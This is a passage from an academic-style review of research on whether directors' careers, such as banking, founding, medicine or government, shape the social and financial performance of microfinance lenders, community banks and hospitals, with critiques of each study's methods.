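Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, ran an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average. The researchers randomly assigned some to answer questions about their jobs and the rest to answer questions about other things. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing which side would earn them about $20 a toss. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but honest reports should average close to 50 percent wins.

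Bankers who had answered questions about other topics reported winning 51.6 percent of the time. Those who had just answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2 percent of the time, which implies that about 26 percent of that group cheated. The questions were assigned at random, so both groups should have contained the same mix of honest and dishonest people. The difference therefore came from thinking about the job, not from who goes into banking.

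Another 80 people from other financial institutions behaved much like the first group, the South China Morning Post reported, while reminding people outside banking of their jobs made no significant difference. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, objected that the experiment can't distinguish a bad business culture from bankers doing what their profession requires when they think about work. The distinction may not matter much for predicting what directors do, because in both readings a person behaves differently when thinking as a banker.

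But Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), ran the experiment with bankers in other countries and did not find that reminding them of their jobs made them cheat more. The original effect may have been specific to certain banks or places, or partly due to chance, because 128 people is a small sample for detecting a difference of under seven percentage points. The banks that agree to let researchers in may also not be typical.

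The original experiment suggests that the same person can act differently depending on which identity is on their mind, but we can't conclude that bankers in general become greedier when they think about banking. Cheating at a coin toss for personal gain is also quite different from voting for higher interest rates that a director believes will keep a lender in business. If directors' behavior also depends on which identity is on their mind, a retired banker whom a charity recruits as its "finance expert" might vote more like a banker than one who joins as a longtime volunteer, but no one has tested this with directors.

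### From answers to votes

Unlike a survey answer, a real vote can lead to a lawsuit, a lost seat or the departure of a major funder. Facing a real decision could push a director toward either profit or mission. A director who says that a lender should never abandon its poorest clients may change their mind when the lender can't pay its staff next month, while one who says that shareholders come first may hesitate to close a clinic whose patients they have met.

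Boards also decide collectively. The Swedish directors sat on boards with nearly nine members on average. Suppose a board of nine, including three employee representatives, had to distribute Corporation D's money, and each director voted according to their group's average answer. The shareholders would win 6–3. The representatives' very different views would affect the result only if they persuaded two other directors or the board compromised on a smaller payment to the workers. A survey of individuals can't measure how often either happens.

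The vignettes also tell respondents that Corporation D must close and that money will be left over, so they have only to decide who should get it. Real directors would first argue about whether closure was necessary, and according to upper echelons theory, this is where their careers should matter most. Careers could therefore affect real votes by changing what directors believe about the organization's situation, even if a future survey found no relation between careers and shareholderism. To test this, researchers would need to give directors ambiguous accounts and client reports, and ask what the problem was before asking what to do about it.

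## Microfinance lenders: who governs and how poor the clients are

Researchers have to compare the boards of real organizations with their results to learn what happens to clients after a board votes, because a survey can't show this. They have done so more often in microfinance than in any other kind of hybrid organization. More than a thousand microfinance lenders around the world run nearly the same business, usually with about seven directors, and the loan sizes in their accounts are a rough measure of how well they serve their mission.

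Rating agencies also describe these lenders in unusual detail. Since the 1990s, specialized agencies such as MicroRate and Planet Rating have assessed lenders that want outside funding, and their public reports cover directors and managers as well as finances. Most global studies of microfinance boards use reports from the same five agencies. The reports leave out many small cooperatives, which never seek a rating, and some of the largest commercial lenders, which use agencies like Standard & Poor's instead. The studies therefore probably underrepresent the lenders under the strongest commercial pressure.

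A more serious problem is that a report usually describes the board once but gives several years of accounts, so researchers assume that the board stayed the same throughout. Mission drift is a change over time, but most of these studies can only compare lenders that have different boards. They can't show whether a lender's loans grew after a banker joined.

### What the average loan can hide

Microfinance researchers call a lender's social performance "outreach". Its breadth is the number of clients, and its depth is how poor they are. Lenders' accounts don't record clients' incomes, so researchers usually infer depth from the average loan, which is the money on loan divided by the number of borrowers. They reason that very poor people can't repay large loans. They often adjust the figure for local prices or incomes, since $500 is a much larger loan in Bangladesh than in Bosnia.

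Some researchers also judge how poor a lender's clients are by the share who are women or who live in rural areas, because banks have neglected both groups. But a woman who borrows may own a successful shop, and a lender whose clients are already mostly women has little room to raise that share.

The average loan can mislead too. Suppose a lender starts with 1,000 market traders who each borrow $200. The table shows three things that could happen next.

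| What the lender does | Clients and loans afterward | Average loan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its traders, many of whose businesses grow | 400 traders at $200, 600 traders at $400 | $320 |
| Adds shopkeepers, whose loans help pay for the small ones | 1,000 traders at $200, 250 shopkeepers at $800 | $320 |
| Replaces some traders with shopkeepers | 600 traders at $200, 400 shopkeepers at $500 | $320 |

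The average rises by 60 percent in every case, but only the lender in the last row has abandoned any clients. For reasons like these, the economists Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz argued in 2011 that a rising average does not prove mission drift.

The total number of clients helps a little, because it rises to 1,250 when the lender adds shopkeepers. But the lender whose clients prospered and the lender that replaced its clients both have 1,000 clients and an average loan of $320. To tell them apart, a researcher would need the size of new clients' first loans, which is still $200 at the first lender and has risen to $500 at the second, but most studies have only the average loan and the total number of clients.

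Hossain, Galbreath and colleagues (2024), in *All in the Family?*, list further problems. Inflation and exchange rates change the average loan even when nothing else changes, and a lender can add borrowers by pushing loans on people who already owe money elsewhere. They still use both measures, as nearly everyone in the field does, because nobody has better data for hundreds of lenders.

### Directors with a stake in the lender

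One of the earliest studies of microfinance boards, by Valentina Hartarska in 2005, used three surveys of Eastern European lenders from 1998 to 2002. *Boards in microfinance institutions* (Mori and Mersland, 2011) reports that Hartarska found better social performance where donors sat on the board, better financial performance where customers did, and worse performance where employees did. Lenders with more independent boards earned higher returns on their assets.

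None of these categories is a professional background. A donor agency, for example, could send a retired banker or a retired nurse to represent it.

Mersland and Strøm (2008), in *Performance and governance in microfinance institutions*, looked for similar patterns in the ratings of 278 lenders in 60 countries. They tested board size, the number of foreign directors, whether the chief executive chaired the board, and whether an internal auditor reported to it. None of these was clearly related to average loan size. Lenders that dealt mainly with individuals made larger loans than those that lent to groups, and bigger lenders made larger loans than smaller ones.

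Boards seemed to matter somewhat more for costs. Operating costs were about 3.7 cents higher per dollar on loan with each additional foreign director, compared with an average of 31 cents. Mersland and Strøm define this variable as a share of the board, but its values run up to six, so they apparently used a count. They suggest that foreign directors bring a culture of higher spending. Lenders with female chief executives had higher returns on assets, but not clearly smaller loans or more clients.

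Mersland and Strøm found that lenders with shareholders did not make clearly larger loans than nonprofits, whereas Cull and colleagues had found a very large gap between commercial microfinance banks and nongovernmental organizations. The results are compatible because Mersland and Strøm compared lenders of similar size with similar lending methods, and their sample includes few large regulated banks. A commercial bank may well serve richer clients partly because it is bigger and lends to individuals.

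They could easily have missed a modest effect of boards on outreach, because they had board details for fewer than 250 lenders, usually from a single year. They also found no improvement in finances or outreach from having donors, employees, customers or creditors on the board.

Mori and Mersland found much larger differences using the same kind of rating reports. They studied 379 lenders in 73 countries and recorded whether each board included at least one director of each type. They estimated differences in the logarithm of the average loan. The last column of the table shows these differences in dollars, calculated from their sample's average loan of $751.

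| Director on the board | Share of boards | Estimated effect on log of average loan | What a $751 loan would become |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Donor | 9% | −4.558 | $8 |
| Creditor | 5% | −3.864 | $16 |
| Customer | 18% | +1.115 | $2,290 |
| Employee | 8% | −6.827 (not statistically clear) | $1 |

No donor could persuade a lender to cut its average loan from $751 to $8, so this estimate is wrong, probably because of the choice of instrumental variables. Mori and Mersland wanted to rule out that good performance attracts certain directors, so they predicted who would sit on each board from three facts about the lender: whether an international organization had started it, whether it was a separate legal entity, and whether it was a nonprofit, a cooperative or a bank. This works only if those facts affect loan size solely by changing who is on the board, but a bank and a nonprofit would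 probably make loans of different sizes even if they had the same directors.

The small number of donors on boards makes the problem worse. Suppose one type of lender makes loans a third smaller than another, and the share of its boards with donors is 9 percentage points higher. A third smaller is about −0.4 on the logarithmic scale, and dividing by 0.09 gives −4.4, close to the estimate in the table. This calculation attributes the entire difference in loan size to a few donors.

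An estimate could have the right direction even if its size is implausible. Customers on the board might favor larger loans because existing customers benefit more from bigger loans for themselves than from small loans for strangers. That would resemble the Swedish employee representatives, who protected workers but not outsiders in general. However, most of the customer directors sat on the boards of cooperatives, so the effect could come from the lenders being cooperatives instead.

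Even the direction of donors' effect on the board is uncertain. The results of Hartarska's 2005 study and of Mori and Mersland's study favor having donors on the board, but Mersland and Strøm found no benefit, nor did Hartarska and Mersland in 2009. It is reasonable to guess that a donor's representative has an incentive to protect a lender's poorest clients, but there is little statistical support for appointing one for that purpose.

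### Founders as directors and as chief executives

Outsiders can check whether a director founded the lender, which is part of the director's background though not an occupation. Hossain and colleagues' findings from 735 nongovernmental lenders in Bangladesh between 2007 and 2017 contradict the expectation that founders defend the mission they started with.

Founders held 39 percent of the board seats on average. Among lenders with the same total amount on loan, an all-founder board would be associated with loans about 17 percent larger and about 16 percent fewer borrowers than a board with no founders. By the same estimate, replacing one director with a founder on a seven-member board would correspond to loans about 2 percent larger, or roughly $3 more on the average loan. The estimated effect was more than twice as large for founders who had a relative on the board.

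The findings of larger loans and fewer borrowers are nearly the same result, because Hossain and colleagues held the total amount on loan constant. If a lender has 10 million taka on loan to 1,000 people, the average loan is 10,000 taka. With the total fixed, that average can rise only if the number of borrowers falls, so a positive result for loan size had to come with a nearly equal negative result for borrowers. The method also leaves out any increase in borrowers that comes from founders raising more money.

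Holding the total amount on loan constant matters a great deal, because small lenders tend to make small loans. In the raw data, lenders with an above-median share of founders on the board had about half as much money on loan as the rest, and their loans were about 5 percent smaller. Without the adjustment, founders' boards would appear to serve slightly poorer people.

Hossain and colleagues argue that founders put their own money into a lender and then want to protect it. That may be true of some founders, but a nongovernmental organization has no shareholders to pay, so it isn't obvious how founders would profit from richer clients. Their result held up in several further tests, including one that matched each year's loans with the previous year's board. But their main model didn't control for where in Bangladesh a lender worked, so founders' boards may be more common in places where people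 borrow more.

Randøy, Strøm and Mersland report better results for founders in *The Impact of Entrepreneur-CEOs in Microfinance Institutions*. They studied 295 rated lenders in 73 countries, 39 percent of which still had a founder as chief executive. The founder-led lenders gained clients faster, paid lower wages and had fewer late repayments. Randøy and colleagues think founders care enough about the mission to work for less and are good at recruiting people who feel the same way.

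They describe this as higher social performance, but it applies only to breadth, meaning the number of clients. Founder-led lenders did not make clearly smaller loans and were no more likely to focus on rural clients. So the two studies of founders conflict less than they seem to. One found faster growth in the number of clients, and the other removed differences in total lending before it examined founders.

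Founders may also behave differently depending on their job, as Jensen and Zajac's results suggested for people from finance. A 2015 study of 63 East African lenders by Mori and colleagues found that having founders on the board made no clear difference to social performance in the short term.

Founder-led lenders may have grown faster simply because they were younger. They were about two years younger than the others, and a lender with 1,000 clients can double in size more easily than one with 50,000. Randøy and colleagues used founding dates to predict which lenders would still have their founder in charge, then used that prediction as an instrumental variable. But a founding date affects growth directly, so this method can't separate the founder's influence from the effect of the lender's age.

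### Chief executives with business degrees

Pascal, Mersland and Mori (2017), in *The influence of the CEO’s business education on the performance*, found that lenders run by business graduates had poorer clients than other lenders, judging by the size of their loans. If business training teaches people to put profit first, we would expect their clients to be richer.

Pascal and colleagues used data on 353 lenders in 76 countries from 1996 to 2011, and recorded whether each chief executive had at least a three-year degree in business or a related field such as banking. About 55 percent did, and most of the others had degrees in other subjects. The lenders run by business graduates earned higher returns, spent less on operations, paid less for their funding and had fewer late repayments. They also made smaller loans on average and had more borrowers. The share of women among their clients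 was not clearly different.

This pattern makes sense if good management makes small loans cheaper to run. Suppose that, after paying for its funding and bad debts, a lender keeps 30 cents a year from each dollar on loan, and that each loan costs $60 a year to run. A loan must then be at least $200 to cover its costs. If a better manager cuts the running cost to $45, the minimum falls to $150, and the lender can serve people it would otherwise have lost money on. Similarly, under the resource view of directors, the skills of bankers on the board may help a lender pay for its mission.

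The lenders led by business graduates also earned more interest per dollar lent, so their borrowers probably paid higher rates. A board that cares about poor clients might accept higher rates as necessary for reaching them or might see those rates as a failure, and average loan size doesn't show which view is right.

Pascal and colleagues also claim that the degree causes the better results, which is harder to establish. Successful lenders might attract business graduates, for instance. Older lenders tend to be larger and more specialized, and so are more likely to hire a business graduate, so Pascal and colleagues used the lender's age as an instrument. They estimated each lender's chance of having a business graduate as chief executive from its age and other characteristics, then tested whether lenders with a higher chance did better.

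This works only if age affects a lender's results solely through the chief executive's education, which is hard to believe. Older lenders have had more time to find clients, and in Mori and Mersland's estimates they generally have more. Mersland and Strøm found weak evidence that older lenders made smaller loans. Either pattern could produce the social results even if business degrees made no difference. The profit results are less open to this objection, since the older lenders in Mersland and Strøm's data were, if anything, worse at covering their costs.

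Randøy and colleagues' study of founders as chief executives also uses what is essentially the lender's age as its instrument. As lenders get older, they become less likely to be run by their founder and more likely to be run by a business graduate, so age can't isolate the effect of either. Randøy and colleagues found fewer late repayments under founders, and the other study found fewer under business graduates. If age matters only through the chief executive, the first result requires younger lenders to have fewer late repayments, and the second requires older lenders to have fewer. At least one of the two effects therefore probably has little to do with the chief executive, although the results don't strictly contradict each other because the samples and control variables differ.

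The instrument is therefore unconvincing, but the basic pattern doesn't depend on it. In a simple comparison of averages, lenders with business graduates in charge made smaller loans and had more borrowers and higher returns. On average, then, having a business graduate in charge was not a sign that a lender served richer people, whether or not the degree caused the difference.

The finding also doesn't carry over directly to directors. A chief executive can reorganize loan officers' routes, renegotiate debts and choose staff. Two Bolivian lenders treated the choice of staff as the key to balancing mission and profit. A director with the same degree can't do any of these things alone. But boards appoint chief executives, and Pascal and colleagues suspect that some boards avoid candidates from business because they fear for the mission. If so, a board of social workers could reject such candidates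 to protect poor clients, and the lender could end up serving fewer of them.

### The missing careers

Almost none of this research records what directors did before they joined the board. Chakrabarty and Bass (2014), in *Corporate Governance in Microfinance Institutions*, seem to come closest. They studied boards' socio-economic expertise and the number of women on them, and conclude that lenders with high operating costs may benefit from more of both. This also fits poorly with the idea that social experts look after the mission and bankers look after the money. But they were studying how lenders stay viable in countries with weak institutions, not how poor the clients were.

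If a study found that lenders with more bankers on the board made larger loans, regulation alone could explain the correlation. Mori and Mersland suggest that bank regulators often keep people without technical banking knowledge off the boards of the lenders they supervise, and they estimate that supervised lenders made loans 33 to 54 percent larger than unsupervised ones. Randøy and colleagues also found larger loans at regulated lenders, but Mersland and Strøm found no clear difference. A nonprofit that obtains a banking license might therefore gain bankers on its board and richer clients in the same year, with neither causing the other.

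The existing research is less consistent than a list of its positive findings would suggest. Pascal and colleagues note that studies of microfinance governance have struggled to find coherent relationships, though they consider the results for chief executives more promising. Those results may look promising partly because researchers have tested many traits on similar data. Studies using rating reports from the same agencies have linked better performance of some kind to chief executives who are women, founders or business graduates. In *The Origin of Chief Executive Officers and Performance in Hybrid Businesses*, Mersland, Beisland and Pascal (2019) studied 353 lenders from the same period as Pascal and colleagues' sample and found that internally recruited chief executives did better than outsiders.

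These four findings are not independent, because the samples overlap and the traits are connected, since a founder can't be an outside hire. If researchers test twenty traits that have no effect, on average one will look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. Null results are also harder to publish, although Mersland and Strøm published one.

Bangladesh may already have the data for a better study. Its microcredit regulator requires lenders to submit information about their directors, and Hossain and colleagues checked each director's curriculum vitae for family ties. The same documents presumably list previous jobs, so researchers could classify the directors of several hundred lenders as bankers, charity workers or something else, and compare their backgrounds with eleven years of loans. Bangladeshi rules also say directors should not serve more than three terms in a row. At lenders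 that follow this rule, some bankers and charity workers must leave boards on a date unrelated to the lender's plans, and researchers could check whether the loans change after they go.

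## Community banks and hospitals: directors' occupations and what their organizations did

Researchers can study directors' careers at American banks and hospitals using the kind of records that microfinance researchers mostly lack. People who want to open a bank have to describe their careers to regulators, and California's hospitals file annual reports that researchers have used to study hospital directors' professions. Both fields contain many hybrids. A community bank lends mainly in its own area, where its shareholders want a return and its neighbors want credit. A nonprofit hospital has to cover its costs while treating some patients who will never pay.

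### Bankers who don't open banks

A group that wants to start a bank must raise capital and obtain a charter, and some groups give up along the way. Almandoz (2012), in *Arriving at the Starting Line*, used archival records of American founding teams' backgrounds to study which teams managed to open a bank. Teams were less likely to open one if a larger share of their founders came from banking and finance, and more likely if more of their founders served on local civic and community boards.

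IESE's *Too many financial experts may be bad for community banking* (2012), a summary by Almandoz's business school, attributes this to the founders' motives. Almandoz interviewed more than 60 bank executives, directors, regulators and consultants. Founders from finance seemed to hesitate longer before committing, and some left for more profitable opportunities. The chairman of one failing group complained that everyone had put up money "except for the bankers on the board." Community leaders had more of their reputation at stake and knew more people who might invest.

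But a bank's failure to open does not always hurt its town. Someone who knows banking may be quicker to spot a bad plan, and quite a few plans in 2008 were bad. The result could also come from selection. A group with a good plan and broad local support will find it easy to recruit well-known residents, while a group that is already struggling may add bankers to impress its regulators.

Teams that were strong in both backgrounds were more likely than others to open in stable periods, and less likely in turbulent ones. Two chief executives told Almandoz that founders rarely fought while they only had to carry out an approved plan, and that conflict was more likely when results differed from expectations. Predicting whether a mixed team had a better chance of opening than others therefore required knowing the state of the economy as well as the team's makeup.

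In *Vive la Résistance*, Marquis and Lounsbury (2007) found that when large national banks bought small local ones, new banks opened in response, particularly where the buyer came from out of town and many bank professionals lived nearby. They interpret this as resistance by professionals who wanted to preserve community banking, though a banker who had lost a job or influence in the takeover also had a personal reason to start a new bank.

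The two studies can both be right. Suppose ten groups try to start a bank in a town with many bankers, and five succeed. In a town with few bankers, four groups try and three succeed. The first town gets more new banks, even though each attempt there is more likely to fail.

### Hot money

Almandoz then looked at how banks behaved after they opened. According to IESE's *Risk-taking by banks* (2015), 420 local banks opened in the United States between June 2006 and September 2009. Almandoz used more than 2,100 documents to study 225 of them and interviewed 73 founders.

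He counted founders with careers in finance, including investment bankers, accountants and insurance providers, as representing a financial logic. Founders who belonged to many voluntary associations, such as the Red Cross, the Boy Scouts or a country club, represented a community logic. Only the financial measure is based on professional background. An accountant who volunteers for the Red Cross could show signs of both logics, and country club membership might reflect a founder's income as much as their commitment to the town.

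The outcome was each bank's position on brokered deposits, money from outside brokerage firms instead of the bank's own customers. A bank with $100 million in local deposits that wants to lend $150 million can get the other $50 million from brokers without spending years winning customers. But if the economy weakens and the brokers' clients take their money elsewhere, the bank has to replace it at a higher interest rate or sell loans at a bad time. Bankers call these deposits "hot money," and regulators treat heavy reliance on them as a warning sign.

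Banks with more founders from finance tended to use brokered deposits extensively. Almandoz thinks these founders wanted the bank to grow large enough to sell. Banks whose founders were more involved in the community tended to avoid brokered deposits and grow more slowly.

Use of brokered deposits is a better measure of a board's choice than average loan size is in microfinance, because a board can set a policy on brokered deposits without relying on loan officers to carry it out. It is still an indirect measure of mission, since a bank could use brokered money to lend to local businesses that nobody else would serve, and a cautious bank that avoids brokered money could turn those businesses down.

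The founders' backgrounds mattered much more on teams of 12 than on teams of seven. Almandoz suggests that people on a large team feel less accountable and behave more as they think someone from their profession should. That fits the experiment in which some bankers cheated more after thinking about their jobs, although the result did not replicate elsewhere.

Majority voting could produce some of this pattern without any change in how people behave. Suppose each finance founder has a 60 percent chance of favoring brokered deposits, each community founder has a 40 percent chance, and all vote independently. A team of seven finance founders would approve the deposits 71 percent of the time, and seven community founders would approve them 29 percent of the time. With 13 founders, the figures would be 77 and 23 percent. The gap grows from 42 to 54 percentage points because a larger group averages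 out individual differences.

Selection is a serious problem here, since founders often choose their colleagues and their strategy together. People who plan to build a bank quickly and sell it will look for partners who have done such deals. A fast-growing suburb may also attract both financiers and banks that need more money than local savers can supply. Almandoz's result is therefore better evidence that founders' careers indicate a bank's plans than that different founders would have changed those plans.

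### Experience and failure

The resource view of directors suggests that bankers bring useful skills to a board, so banks with more bankers on their boards should survive more often. Almandoz and Tilcsik tested this in *When experts become liabilities* (2016), using data on 1,307 American community banks from 1996 to 2012, a period with two recessions. They counted "domain experts," directors whose main professional experience was in banking. Boards averaged ten directors, and most had at least two domain experts.

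In the full sample, the share of bankers on the board had no clear relationship with the bank's survival. Among banks facing a lot of uncertainty, those with a higher share were more likely to fail. Almandoz and Tilcsik describe three conditions of high uncertainty in LSE Business Review's *Experts on corporate boards* (2016): rapid growth in assets, lending in unusual markets with varied clients, and intense local competition.

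A pattern like this is easy to miss in an average. Suppose having many bankers on the board raises the chance of failure from 10 to 20 percent at fast-growing banks and makes no difference elsewhere. If one bank in ten is growing fast, the overall failure rate rises by only one percentage point.

Almandoz and Tilcsik draw their explanations from earlier psychological research and from interviews with 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants. Experts can be overconfident, set in their ways and slow to notice that a market has changed. One chief executive said that boards with many bankers "reach for loans a little bit more," whereas people from other fields are more careful. Directors who aren't bankers may also defer to those who are. IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016) reports that the chief executive of a bank with few experts on its board said nobody was afraid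 to raise a concern, since there was no one with "massive banking experience" to offend.

The interviews make these explanations plausible, but they don't show what caused the failures. A bank that has decided to expand into construction lending may recruit bankers who know that market, and then fail because construction collapses. Regulators may press a troubled bank to appoint experienced directors. In either case, the bankers would arrive before the failure without having caused it. Comparing banks that grow equally fast could also understate the harm bankers do, because a board helps decide how fast its bank grows, and bankers may push for growth.

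These results seem to contradict the earlier ones on founding teams. In turbulent periods, mixed founding teams split and gave up, whereas established banks with too many directors from one profession were more likely to fail under uncertainty. This may be because founders who disagree can walk away, so the bank never opens, while directors of an open bank who disagree about a risky loan may simply not make the loan.

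These findings also can't show whether bankers favor profit over community, because a failed bank serves neither its investors nor its town. They do suggest that adding another financial expert to a hybrid organization's board doesn't necessarily make the organization safer. Almandoz and Tilcsik recommend balancing experts with people from other professions, especially when the organization faces high uncertainty.

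### Who sits on hospital boards

Knowing how doctors and financiers get onto hospital boards helps in comparing what they do there. In *Control Without Ownership*, Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025) compared the boards of 21 large nonprofit hospital systems with those of 14 publicly traded for-profit systems from 2009 to 2018. They also collected directors' biographies for a subset of the systems. "Affiliated" directors have ties to the system, such as being employees.

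| | Nonprofit systems | For-profit systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average board size | 19.8 | 9.0 |
| Affiliated directors who are doctors | 43% | 0% |
| Affiliated directors with an MBA | 16% | 41% |
| Unaffiliated directors who have worked in health care | 39% | 61% |
| Unaffiliated directors who have worked in hospitals | 25% | 47% |
| Unaffiliated directors whose current occupation is finance | 12% | 28% |

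A researcher who records only a director's occupation, such as "doctor" or "financier", will miss differences in directors' ties to the hospital and in their financial rewards. A doctor on a nonprofit board is often on the hospital's own medical staff, and so votes on matters affecting their own workplace. None of the affiliated directors at the for-profit systems was a doctor, so any doctor on one of those boards came from outside. The median outside director of a for-profit system also earned about $270,000 a year and held $594,000 in the company's shares, while nonprofit directors usually received nothing.

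People from finance are far more common on the boards of top-ranked nonprofit hospitals than in Lewellen and colleagues' sample. In *Professional Backgrounds of Board Members at Top-Ranked US Hospitals*, Gondi, Kishore and McWilliams (2023) could classify 529 of the 567 directors at 15 leading academic medical centers, and 44 percent worked in finance, including real estate and insurance. Only 13 percent were doctors and about 1 percent were nurses.

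Gondi and colleagues suggest that a board's composition may reveal a hospital's goals, and that hospitals and directors may influence each other, but they did not measure how any hospital behaved. The boards they studied had 38 members on average, far too many to supervise a budget closely, and some of the financiers were probably there to give or raise money. Lewellen and colleagues cite a study of New York nonprofits in which directors of larger boards gave more. A fund manager who has a seat because of a donation may have little influence on what the hospital charges.

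### Doctors, officials and owners

Ge Bai, an accounting researcher, compared for-profit and nonprofit hospitals in California to see whether directors' occupations had the same relationship with social performance in both. Sarto and Veronesi (2016), in *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, describe Bai's measure of social performance. It adds the cost of unpaid care to the hospital's net spending on education and research, then divides the total by gross patient revenue. A hospital with $500 million in revenue that spent $10 million on unpaid care, $3 million on education and $2 million on research would score 3 percent.

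This score reflects a hospital's mission more closely than average loan size reflects a lender's. But part of it depends on circumstances a board can't easily change. A hospital in a poor district will treat more people who can't pay, whoever its directors are, and a teaching hospital will spend more on education. Unpaid care also usually includes bills the hospital tried but failed to collect, as well as treatment it meant to give away.

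Bai found these associations:

| On the board | For-profit hospitals | Nonprofit hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government officials | Lower social performance | Higher social performance |
| Doctors | Higher social performance | No clear relationship |
| More directors in total | Lower social performance | Higher social performance |

Government officials are the clearest case of one occupation predicting opposite things under different owners, possibly because nonprofit and for-profit hospitals appoint them for different reasons. A nonprofit hospital has to provide enough "community benefit" to keep its federal tax exemption, and an official on the board may press for more of it. A for-profit hospital has no such exemption. It might appoint a former official for help with permits or public contracts, much as companies that depend on government decisions appoint more directors with political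 backgrounds.

Selection could explain both parts of this result without the officials having changed what the hospitals spent. Officials may agree to join nonprofit hospitals that already do a lot for their communities, and for-profit hospitals that hire political insiders may already be more focused on their commercial interests.

Doctors on the board may matter more at for-profit hospitals because fewer other people there speak for patients. De Andrade Costa makes roughly this argument in *Essays on charity care provision by hospitals*, suggesting that doctors know more about what patients need and so soften the conflict between owners and the community. An additional doctor might change less at a nonprofit. Lewellen and colleagues cite economic theory from the 1970s in which powerful employees, including doctors, already effectively control nonprofit hospitals. If so, doctors would have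 influence with or without a board seat.

Doctors can also have interests of their own. According to Sarto and Veronesi, Brickley and colleagues studied 228 nonprofit hospitals and found that those with more doctors on the board received fewer private donations. Brickley and colleagues think donors worry that the doctors will use the hospital's resources to increase their own incomes. Another possible explanation is that hospitals with few donors to please have more board seats to spare for doctors. The difference in donations probably has little effect on charity care, because donations make up only about 1 percent of revenue at the nonprofit hospitals in Lewellen and colleagues' data.

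The difference between for-profits and nonprofits is less certain for doctors than for officials. A significant result in one group and an insignificant result in the other are not enough to show that ownership matters. Suppose having a doctor on the board is associated with 0.8 points more social spending at for-profits and 0.4 points more at nonprofits, each with a margin of error of 0.6. Only the first estimate is distinguishable from zero, but the gap between them is 0.4 with a margin of error of about 0.85, so the real effect could be the same in both.

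*The effect of physician board membership on uncompensated care provision* (De Andrade Costa, 2014) is a stronger test of whether doctors on the board matter at all. It follows California hospitals from 1997 to 2010 and uses fixed effects, so a hospital's location or teaching status can't explain the result unless it changes. The dissertation version, which ends in 2009, found that doctors on the board were associated with more unpaid care, both across all hospitals and at for-profits alone. But if a hospital added doctors to its board in the same year that it expanded its emergency department, the expansion could explain the extra unpaid care.

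Bai also found that the presence of doctors on a for-profit board was related to social performance, but the proportion of doctors was not. One possible explanation is that doctors matter because they tell the board about patients, and one doctor may be enough for that. If they mattered through their votes, a third or fourth should help to build a majority. Bai suggests that doctors tend to agree about community spending, in which case a second doctor would also add little.

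Researchers who combine for-profits and nonprofits can miss these patterns completely. They can allow for a difference by adding a term that applies only to one type of owner:

*social spending = a + b × official + c × for-profit + d × (official × for-profit)*

"Official" is 1 if a government official sits on the board and 0 otherwise, and "for-profit" is 1 if the hospital is for-profit and 0 otherwise. Suppose *b* is 1 and *d* is −2. Having an official on the board is then associated with one point more social spending at a nonprofit and one point less at a for-profit (1 − 2 = −1). Suppose also that officials are equally common in both groups. If half the hospitals are for-profit, a regression without the interaction term will show no effect. If 80 percent are nonprofits, it will show an increase of 0.6 points, which is incorrect for both groups.

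In a looser parallel from the bank studies, bankers ran the national banks that bought up local competitors, and bankers also founded new local banks in response. The two groups had different employers and different ties to the town. However, none of the bank studies compares otherwise similar directors under different types of owner, so the evidence that ownership can reverse what an occupation predicts comes mostly from hospitals in one state.

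### Nonprofits compared with each other

Ownership can't explain differences among nonprofits, and directors' professions have predicted rather little about them. The most direct test is Zheng Wang's 2014 dissertation, *The effect of directors' professional background on financial and philanthropic performance*, which followed 215 nonprofit hospitals in California from 2007 to 2012. It tested the hypothesis that directors' backgrounds predict how well hospitals do financially and how much they do for charity. The data did not support it.

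Religious careers were the one background that stood out. Hospitals with a larger share of directors from such careers had weaker finances, though less so where competition was strong. The hospital's history could explain this link. A religious order that founded a hospital may have the right to appoint part of its board, and it may have built the hospital in a poor neighborhood a century ago. Replacing the directors would not change the hospital's location. The finding may also be a coincidence, since Wang tested several backgrounds.

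Other researchers have compared philanthropic-style boards, which are typically large and drawn from many parts of the community, with corporate-style boards, which are smaller, focus more on strategy and give managers a bigger role. Alexander and Lee (2006), in *Does Governance Matter?*, found that hospitals with corporate-style boards were likely to be more efficient, admit more patients and have a larger share of the local market. Cash flow and the share of beds in use were generally unrelated to board style. The differences were bigger at freestanding hospitals than at those in a system, perhaps because a system's head office makes many of the important decisions.

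A hospital that admits more patients could be pursuing mission or profit, since it might be serving more poor people or attracting more well-insured ones. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of directors' careers, because corporate-style and philanthropic boards differ in several other ways. A hospital that outgrows its neighbors may also adopt a corporate board because it has become harder to run. Adopting the corporate style does not necessarily push doctors out. Gu (2009), in *An assessment of the relationship between board composition and healthcare organization*, observed leading nonprofit hospitals moving toward the corporate model and found that the better performers had smaller boards with a higher percentage of doctors.

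The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) reports that 35 percent of health system boards paid their members in 2024, up from 25 percent in 2018, which is one sign that the corporate style is spreading. The amounts had been small in the nonprofit systems that Lewellen and colleagues studied, averaging $6,690 where directors were paid. But if fees grow, a financier who joins for the money may behave differently from one who joins as a donor, even though both would have the same listed occupation.

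Counting the doctors on a board may also overstate their influence. Ibrahim, Angelidis and Howard, in *Extent Of Director Involvement In The Strategic Management Process*, surveyed 224 directors of 19 hospitals and found that those with health care backgrounds were less engaged than their colleagues in most areas of strategy. They might be busy with patients or leave strategy to the businesspeople. Either way, a board with four doctors could make decisions that mainly reflect its other members' views.

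*The Association between Board Composition, Board Governance and Charity Care* uses nonprofit hospitals' tax returns to test whether a board's makeup is related to its decisions about which patients qualify for free treatment, and then whether those decisions are related to the amount of charity care. A board can vote on eligibility rules, but total spending also depends on how many poor patients arrive, so a link between doctors on the board and the rules would be more informative than one between doctors and spending.

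Doctors are more consistently associated with better care. Sarto and Veronesi reviewed 19 quantitative studies of clinicians in hospital leadership, and nearly all those that looked at quality found better care where clinicians had a larger role. In English public hospitals, for example, boards with more clinicians had better quality ratings. About 84 percent of the studies compared hospitals at a single point in time, so good hospitals may just be more willing to promote their doctors. Still, the pattern suggests that a hospital's mission has at least two parts, treating its patients well and treating people who can't pay, and that a doctor on the board might help with the first without affecting the second.

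### The chief executive's seat

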